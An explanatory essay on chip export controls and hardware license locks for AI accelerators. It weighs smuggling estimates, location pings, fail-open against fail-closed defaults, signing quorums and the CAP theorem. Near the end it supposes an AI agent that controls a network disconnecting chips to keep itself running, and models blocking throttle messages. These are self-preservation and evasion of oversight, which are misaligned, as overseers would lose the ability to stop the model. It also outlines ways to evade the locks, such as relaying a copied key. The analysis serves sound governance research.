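China's suspicion was not unreasonable, since a buyer cannot easily confirm that a foreign chip has no hidden off-switch, and an American congressman was openly proposing an off-switch. The suspicion was also commercially useful, because it gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips. Beijing has also objected to the current package. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covers its response in July to the plan to put the three measures in the defense bill.

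Some American critics think that tracking alone is dangerous. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn the location of chips in sensitive government systems, or disable the chips. It also objects that the Senate bill calls for a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, which it considers a kill switch in effect. The June amendment omits that study.

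The warning about disabling chips applies much more strongly to a lock than to software that only answers location requests. An attacker who takes over a lock can use it to stop the chip, but one who takes over the location software would need a further flaw to do that. Location data is at risk in both cases.

### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says, however, that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions by saying "yeah, of course we can do this," but never put it in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

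Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's own software is better evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could show which country the chips are in. Faisal reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require customers outside the United States that rent out computing power to use the software, and that the software could track processors for government audits.

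Reber's software was optional, but these customers now have to accept it. It is still not a kill switch. It also does not fully answer the industry association, because a customer who cooperates is easier to track than one who is trying to deceive the software.

### How many chips smugglers divert

Supporters of the bill mostly cite smuggling. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that they will not reach the Chinese military. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators on December 3 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

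The best-known estimate is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites this estimate in an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. That many chips would provide as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

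The total amount of smuggling is very uncertain. Indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum, and researchers have to estimate the rest. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether 50 percent or 90 percent of smuggling is hidden. If 50 percent is hidden, the true total is twice the known amount, and if 90 percent is hidden, it is ten times as much.

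Smuggling is hard to detect partly because chips change hands often. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and most chips never enter the United States, where American police could stop them.

### What CSET found about location checks

Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and pings. The researchers found that only physical inspections and pings were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others fell short on security, and some on accuracy or verifiability too.

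The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of pings and physical inspections. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET therefore prefers pings, with inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. But Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations.

Location checks that rely on signal delay are inconclusive when the chip responds slowly. A trusted server measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most about 100 kilometers of distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most about 1,000 kilometers away and cannot be in mainland China. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to about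 4,000 kilometers away, a range that includes much of China, or it could be next door on a slow network.

Because a delay can make a chip look farther from the server than it is, but never closer, only a fast answer is strong evidence of the chip's location. Accuracy also depends on where the servers are. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, so confirming that a chip there is not in China would require a nearby server and an answer in little more than a millisecond.

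Even a fast answer shows only that something holding the chip's secret key is nearby. A smuggler who managed to copy the key could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

### What a missed ping proves

A missing response is weaker evidence that a chip has been moved than a slow response is. The chip may be in China, but it may also be switched off, in storage, under repair or behind a new firewall.

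Suppose an exporter tracks 100,000 chips with a weekly check, and smugglers have taken 1,000 of them, which never respond. Suppose also that 2 percent of the other 99,000 miss a given week's check for innocent reasons. A rule that disabled every chip that missed the check would disable 1,980 lawful chips and 1,000 smuggled ones, or nearly two lawful chips for each smuggled one.

Waiting makes a chip's silence much stronger evidence of smuggling. If owners fix 95 percent of the innocent failures within a month, only 99 of those failures remain, and about 91 percent of the chips still silent are smuggled. But the smuggler has been able to use them for that month. Under the Chip Security Act, this delay would be the "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism, and the Commerce Department would decide its length.

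Chips in one data center share a connection, so they also tend to stop responding in groups. Investigators may be able to explain hundreds of missed pings with one call or visit, but at first they can't tell a diverted shipment from a cut cable.

### How soon anyone could act

Few officials would be available to follow up on silent chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would add enough work at BIS for 10 full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That work includes writing regulations, processing license applications and preparing reports to Congress. If all 10 employees worked only on the 2,980 silent chips in the example, each would have about 300 to investigate.

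The investigation would rarely recover the chip, because American officials cannot seize hardware in a Chinese data center. The bill also gives them no way to switch the chip off. Feldgoise says the aim of enforcement is instead to find and disrupt large smuggling rings so that fewer chips are smuggled later. Location checks would supply leads and force smugglers to spend money on avoiding detection, though he thinks nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. By comparison, one of Petrie's week-long licenses would expire and stop the chip without any investigation.

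If the June wording became law in December 2026, the Commerce Department would have until about July 2027 to report on possible tracking mechanisms and until December 2027 to require them. The original bill allowed only 180 days. Improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until late 2030. The requirement would apply to chips when someone exports them or transfers them abroad, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably already taken to China.

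Supporters hope that tracking will also make lawful trade easier. The original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, suggested that better detection of smuggling could justify more flexible export controls and larger shipments to more countries. The June amendment calls for the Commerce Department to recommend such changes. A country that wanted more chips would then have a reason to keep its location checks working, even though its existing chips would run without them.

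An attacker could still abuse a tracking system that fails open by knocking out the trusted servers. This would cause thousands of missed pings at once, making a smuggler's chips hard to pick out. But lawful chips would keep working during the attack, whereas they might stop if their licenses depended on the pings.

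## Weighing the two errors when every device shares one root of trust

Whether to stop a chip that has lost contact depends on how likely someone is to be evading control, and on how much harm would come from wrongly stopping the chip or wrongly letting it run. For a single chip, these factors combine into a simple rule, but the rule is much less useful when one fault can cut off every chip at once.

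### The rule for one device

Suppose a chip cannot verify its permission, and let p be the probability that someone is evading control. A wrong halt costs H and a wrong permission costs E. Halting is a mistake only if the owner is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p)H. Letting the chip run is a mistake only if someone is evading control, so its expected cost is pE. Halting is therefore cheaper when:

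p > H / (H + E)

For illustration, if H is 1 and E is 99, the threshold is 1 percent. It rises to 10 percent if E is 9 and to 50 percent if E equals H.

In the earlier example of 100,000 tracked chips, smugglers had taken about a third of the chips that missed a weekly check. If the threshold is 1 percent, all of those chips should stop at once, but if it is 50 percent, they should keep running until a month of silence has raised the probability of smuggling to 91 percent. People who agree on every fact about the smuggling could still disagree about the default because they assign different values to E.

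The probability also depends on how many other chips are silent. If a network failure cut off all 100,000 chips, only 1 percent of the silent ones would be smuggled, which is at the lower threshold. A single chip going silent is much stronger evidence of evasion, but a chip can't detect whether others are silent too, so it has to respond the same way in both cases.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

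A degraded mode is often no better than the less harmful of the two extremes, full speed and a complete halt. Suppose a chip running at a fifth of its normal speed causes an honest owner four-fifths of the loss H and still lets an evader do a fifth of the harm E. Below the threshold, full speed does less harm than slowing the chip, and above it, a complete halt does.

Slowing the chip helps when it hurts evaders more than honest owners. A hospital might manage with slow answers from an AI model, while someone training a large model might find the same speed useless. If the slowdown caused the honest owner a harm of 0.5 and reduced the harm from evasion from 99 to 20 (again, illustrative numbers), it would be the option with the least expected harm when the probability of evasion is between about 0.6 and 2.4 percent.

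In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to slow AI work without disabling the rest of the chip, because they argue that a full shutdown also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100 accelerator, they restricted the L2 cache, a fast memory shared by the whole chip. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the stage in which a language model reads a prompt by up to 80 percent, but barely affected the stage in which it writes the answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing stage instead.

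This kind of control could separate some uses from others. One way to trigger the slowdown is a signed message from a trusted authority, but Ma and colleagues expect that people or the AI model itself may try to block the message. Designers would still have to decide whether a chip should slow down when it loses contact with the authority.

### When all the chips fail together

The single-device rule assumes the harms from separate mistakes simply add up. Suppose each of a million chips has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of halting wrongly. If the chips fail independently, about 100 halt each day, and the number is nearly always between 70 and 130. Owners can plan for that by keeping a few spares.

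Now suppose the chips share one root of trust, which has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day. An average of 100 chips still halt per day, but on almost every day none do, and about once every 27 years all million halt together. The chance of at least one such shutdown in a given decade is about 31 percent.

The two cases halt the same number of chips on average, but halting every chip at once does more harm because none are left to take over the work. When only 100 chips halt, the other 999,900 can take over. If the harm rose with the square of the number of chips halted on the same day, the shared root would cause about 10,000 times as much harm on average. The square is only an example, and the true relationship would depend on what the chips were doing.

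Dividing the chips among ten independent roots would make partial failures more common and a total failure extremely unlikely. Some group of 100,000 chips would halt about every 2.7 years. If harm still grows with the square of the number of chips halted, the average harm would be a tenth of that with a single root. This is another reason to give batches of chips separate keys, as Petrie suggests.

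Evasion also becomes more serious as the number of chips grows. Petrie's design is mainly meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, since a thief with one accelerator can't train a leading AI model. A stolen key that unlocks every chip is therefore much more dangerous than a few chips that evade the controls.

The threshold for a whole fleet therefore depends on whether the harm per chip rises faster for halting or for evasion. Suppose halting all the chips at once makes each halt 1,000 times as harmful, so H is 1,000 per chip, while E stays at 99. The threshold then rises from 1 percent to 91 percent. If mass evasion is also 1,000 times as harmful per chip, the threshold falls back to 1 percent.

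### How long a license should last

Longer licenses let chips keep running through longer outages. If each license lasts for a time T, owners renew only at expiry, and the expiry dates are evenly staggered, an outage of length D halts a share D/T of the chips, and all of them once D reaches T.

If owners renew halfway through each license, every chip has at least T/2 left when the outage begins, so none halts until T/2 has passed. The chips then halt at a steady rate until the last one stops at T.

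Early renewal protects honest owners from outages but slows revocation. After the authority decides to revoke permission, owners can keep running for an average of half of T if they renew at expiry, and three-quarters of T if they renew halfway through. The maximum is the whole of T under either schedule, for an owner who renewed just before the decision.

A 12-hour outage would have these effects:

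| License length | Chips halted if owners renew at expiry | Chips halted if owners renew at half-life | Longest a revoked owner can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | None, but halts begin after 12 hours | 1 day |
| 30 days | 1.7% | None, and halts begin after 15 days | 30 days |

In a fleet of a million chips that renew their licenses at expiry, a 12-hour outage would halt 500,000 chips with one-day licenses or about 17,000 with 30-day licenses. Renewing one-day licenses early leaves no margin in this example, and a 13-hour outage would halt about 83,000 chips.

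These results depend on staggered expiry dates. After a long outage, most owners would renew within a few hours of each other, so their licenses would later expire together. If they renewed only at expiry, a short outage at that time could halt nearly all the chips. The authority could prevent this by slightly randomizing the length of licenses.

Some proposals would give every chip the same expiry date. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states jointly sign the firmware that contains the rules for AI chips. Each version might last three months, and a chip that has not installed a new version by then locks down. If the states couldn't agree on the next version, every chip under the agreement would lock down and stay locked until they did, even if all the networks and keys were working.

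### How many signers to require

A quorum can make both forgery and stoppage less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five signers independently has a 1 percent chance of being compromised and a 1 percent chance of being unavailable during a license period. An attacker can forge a license by compromising as many signers as the rule requires. The chips stop if fewer than that number are available.

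| Signatures required | Chance of forgery | Chance of stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |

The three-of-five rule is symmetrical because an attacker has to compromise three signers to forge a license, and three have to be unavailable to stop the chips. Either failure can happen through ten combinations of three signers, each with a probability of about 0.01<sup>3</sup>, so the chance of each failure is about 10 in a million. With a single signer, it would be 1 in 100.

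A shared flaw removes most of the gain from having several signers, as it does with sensors in a chemical plant. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all five signers use software with the same exploitable bug, the chance of forgery is about 1 in 1,000, and adding more signers with that software doesn't lower it. Nor does adding them lower the chance of a stoppage from a shared fault that takes all of them offline. Governments may also act as a bloc, so their refusals to sign are unlikely to be independent.

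Under the proposal for jointly signed firmware, every major state or bloc would have to sign new rules, but a smaller number, such as a majority, could extend the existing ones to keep the chips running. This prevents any one state from stopping all the chips by refusing to sign. If only three blocs take part, though, two of them could still withhold an extension and make demands of the third.

Making extensions easier creates a way to evade the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that if one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centers. It also suggests operating licenses that any one of several major states can sign, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This arrangement is in the top row of the table, where the risk of stoppage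 is very low and the risk of forgery is highest.

Voting inside a chip has similar problems. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting them vote when they disagree, but note that this may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the chip.

### When the repair needs the thing that failed

A halt is much worse if it also disables the equipment needed to end it. This happened on a small scale with factory-reset Chromecasts, which had to get online to download the certificate they needed to get online. Facebook's outage on October 4, 2021 was a much larger example.

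Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the outage began during routine maintenance on its backbone, the fiber network that links its data centers. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected all of it, and a bug kept an audit tool from blocking the command. Communications of the ACM notes that the exact command and bug are uncertain, and Facebook declined to add to its account.

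A rule that was reasonable for one site led to a second failure. Facebook ran servers at many locations for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. If a location lost contact with the data centers, which suggested a bad connection, its DNS servers withdrew the routes that let the rest of the internet reach them. When only one location does this, others can presumably take its place. This time all the locations lost contact and withdrew their routes together, so nobody outside could reach the DNS servers, although they were still working.

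Engineers could not use their normal connections to the data centers, and their separate emergency network was down too. Many of the tools they would have used to investigate also depended on DNS. Facebook sent staff to the data centers, where security measures slowed them further by making the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even in person.

Services couldn't all restart at once when the connection was restored. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden increase could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Staff brought services back gradually, drawing on earlier drills in which they had shut down whole regions. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

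Facebook still thought its strict security was worth the slower recovery. That seems fair for a company whose engineers could eventually get in and fix the machines. But staff who reach a locked chip still need a valid license, and they may be unable to get one.

If governance locks covered all processors, they could create a circular dependency in which the license servers need a network, the network's routers need electricity, and the computers controlling the power grid need licenses. After a long enough outage, none of these could restart first. Locks on AI accelerators alone are less likely to cause this problem, because license servers and routers can run on ordinary processors. It could still arise if network or power companies came to depend on AI models running on locked chips. The authority could break the circular dependency by keeping some unlocked computers for signing, communications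 and power control, and regularly testing that they can start on their own.

Even without a loop, restarting could take a long time. In Petrie's embedded off-switch design, the allowance starts at zero at every power-on, so a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each would need a billion new licenses after a general blackout. An authority equipped only for Petrie's normal load of about 23,000 signatures a second would take 12 hours to issue them. The electrical load would be another reason to restart slowly, since a million accelerators drawing 1,200 watts each would use 1.2 gigawatts.

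### Why no protocol can avoid the choice

Better communication software can make disconnections rarer, but it can't tell a chip what the authority has decided during one. A result in computer science called the CAP theorem explains why. The initials stand for consistency, availability and partition tolerance:

- Consistency means that anyone who reads a piece of data gets the latest version.
- Availability means that every request to a working computer gets a response.
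- Partition tolerance means that the system keeps its guarantees even when the network loses messages between its parts.

The computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that no web service could guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch proved it in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Their proof divides a network into two groups and assumes that every message between them is lost. If someone changes a value in one group, a computer in the other group does not receive the update, so it must either return the old value or give no answer.

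A disconnected governance chip receives no messages whether or not the authority has revoked its permission, so it has to behave the same way in both cases. If it is designed to run while disconnected, it keeps running even after a revocation, and if it is designed to stop, it also stops for an honest owner whose permission is still valid.

Gilbert and Lynch prove that the result holds even if every computer has a clock. A computer can use its clock to measure how long a silence has lasted, but not to determine what the authority decided in the meantime. Clocks do allow a compromise in which a computer waits for a set time and then uses the last value it received. The system can then guarantee that the old value is replaced within a certain time after the network recovers. An expiring license limits how long a chip can use old information even if the network never recovers. The chip stops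 when the license expires, so this design gives up availability.

In an article republished by InfoQ, Brewer writes that when a program reaches its time limit, it must either cancel the operation or go ahead and risk an inconsistency. Trying again only postpones this choice, and retrying forever amounts to canceling. He also thinks people have read too much into his theorem, since disconnections are rare and a system can make a different choice for each kind of operation.

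A cash machine that has lost contact with the bank can safely accept deposits, but it can't check whether a customer has enough money for a withdrawal. Brewer explains that many machines therefore allow withdrawals up to a limit, perhaps $200. The bank accepts this small risk because it can later charge the customer a fee and demand repayment.

A chip license with a fixed allowance of computation is like a bank's limit on withdrawals, and a rule that always permits small jobs is like always accepting deposits. But a bank can correct most of its mistakes afterward. If someone used the allowance to finish training a dangerous model, revoking the license later would not eliminate the model.

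### What an attacker gains from an outage

If chips fail closed, an attacker can stop every chip that shares the root by cutting off the supply of licenses. A hostile state might do this before a conflict, just as it might attack the command of a nuclear force. A criminal might do it to demand a ransom. Suppose an hour of one accelerator's work is worth $2. Stopping a million accelerators would then cost their owners $48 million a day, so an attack that costs a few million dollars could be worthwhile. The attacker's possible gain grows with the number of chips that share a root.

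Long licenses with early renewal make this attack much harder. If 30-day licenses were renewed after 15 days, the attacker would have to maintain the outage for another 15 days before the first chip stopped.

If chips fail open, an evader can escape control by disconnecting their own machines. The authority might respond by letting disconnected chips run only when there is good evidence of a widespread outage. An evader would then have to cause a widespread outage, which is harder, but the rule would give them a reason to attack a service they could otherwise ignore.

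One of the parties that sign licenses could be the attacker. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a state that has secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips. That state could refuse to sign anything new, shutting down its rivals' chips while its own kept running. This attack works only if the other chips fail closed and the rules let one state block both updates and extensions.

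An attacker may not need a complete outage. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied an emergency vehicle that requests right of way from a traffic signal. The signal changes only after the roadside computer shows that nobody has tampered with it. An attacker who can't forge that evidence might still flood the communication channel and delay the decision until it is too late, and the system then refuses the request.

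Their system records whether it refused because of tampering, old evidence or a late decision, so that staff can tell a delay from a break-in. They combined a driving simulator with real security hardware and found that the evidence was recent enough to act on in about three-quarters of the conditions they modeled. Every failure was due to old evidence, not a late decision, partly because their rule counts any late decision as also relying on old evidence. But the result still shows that a check can fail because of how often the system refreshes its evidence, without any attack or broken equipment.

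An AI system might also try to exploit the default. Ma and colleagues consider a model that works as an agent on the host computer, with permission to run programs and change files. If the chips failed open, an agent that controlled the network could keep itself running by disconnecting them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that verifying emergency mechanisms against both human error and exploitation by increasingly capable AI is a significant challenge.

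### Two kinds of irreversible harm

The strictest proposals rest on the view that a single evasion could cause permanent harm. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to block training runs above a set amount of computation, partly through expiring chip licenses. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that such runs could lead to catastrophe, including permanent loss of human control over AI. They also think that dangerous capabilities may be impossible to predict, so the safest time to act is before training. On this view, E is so large that the threshold is close to zero, and any unexplained silence justifies a halt.

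*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But that figure is for AI development as a whole. For one evasion to cause such an outcome, someone would have to gather enough chips, train a dangerous model, and then lose control of it or misuse it before anyone could intervene.

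A worldwide halt might also be irreversible. If hospital computers, payment systems and power grids all stopped, people would start dying within hours or days, and a recovery loop could keep the machines off for much longer. If an attacker had destroyed the signing keys, chips with a hardwired public key would never restart. Someone who considers the harm from evasion almost unlimited therefore has to consider whether the harm from a halt could be almost unlimited too. If so, the threshold rule offers little guidance, because it depends on the ratio of two harms that nobody can estimate well.

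Comparing probabilities is more useful. Suppose a shared root that fails closed has the 31 percent chance per decade of a total halt calculated above. Suppose also that failing open would create a 10 percent chance per decade of a large evasion, and that 1 in 100 such evasions would cause irreversible harm. For simplicity, assume each default completely prevents the other kind of failure. All these figures are illustrative.

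| Default and devices covered | Chance of the failure per decade | Chance that it is irreversible | Chance of irreversible harm per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 10% | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| Fail closed, AI accelerators only | 31% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% |
| Fail closed, all computers | 31% | 1 in 10 | 3% |

With these numbers, failing closed is about three times safer than failing open if the lock covers only AI accelerators, but about 30 times more dangerous if it covers all computers. Other assumptions can reverse either result. If half of all large evasions caused irreversible harm, failing open would carry a 5 percent risk, and failing closed would be safer even for all computers. If halting accelerators were irreversible 1 time in 100, failing open would be safer for accelerators too.

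### Accelerators and everything else

Leaving ordinary computers out removes most of the danger from a halt and probably weakens protection against evasion only a little. Training a leading AI model takes a large cluster of accelerators, while hospitals and power grids mostly depend on other machines. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes enforcement only on specialized AI chips, not on personal communication devices. It also says governments could likely exempt consumer graphics cards, because intelligence agencies and data center inspectors would probably notice anyone gathering enough of them for a large cluster.

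Halting only the accelerators would still affect other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that unplugging a whole data center in an emergency would harm any important non-AI computing there, so it recommends keeping AI chips and other computers in separate facilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes moving a task such as driving onto specialized systems after a shutdown. This works only if those systems don't depend on the same lock.

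Accelerators could also respond differently according to their use. Chips for AI research could stop when the signing states disagree, while chips that run finished models for critical services could fall back on a fixed list of permitted work. The paper on international security applications considers this arrangement but says the fallback would be very hard to build into early versions. Owners might also move research onto the less restricted chips unless the fallback could reliably detect it.

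Stopping accelerators will probably do more harm as hospitals, network operators and power companies use more AI. It could therefore be safe for a lock to fail closed when the chips leave the factory but dangerous five years later. If the default is built into the circuit, nobody can change it after the chips are made.
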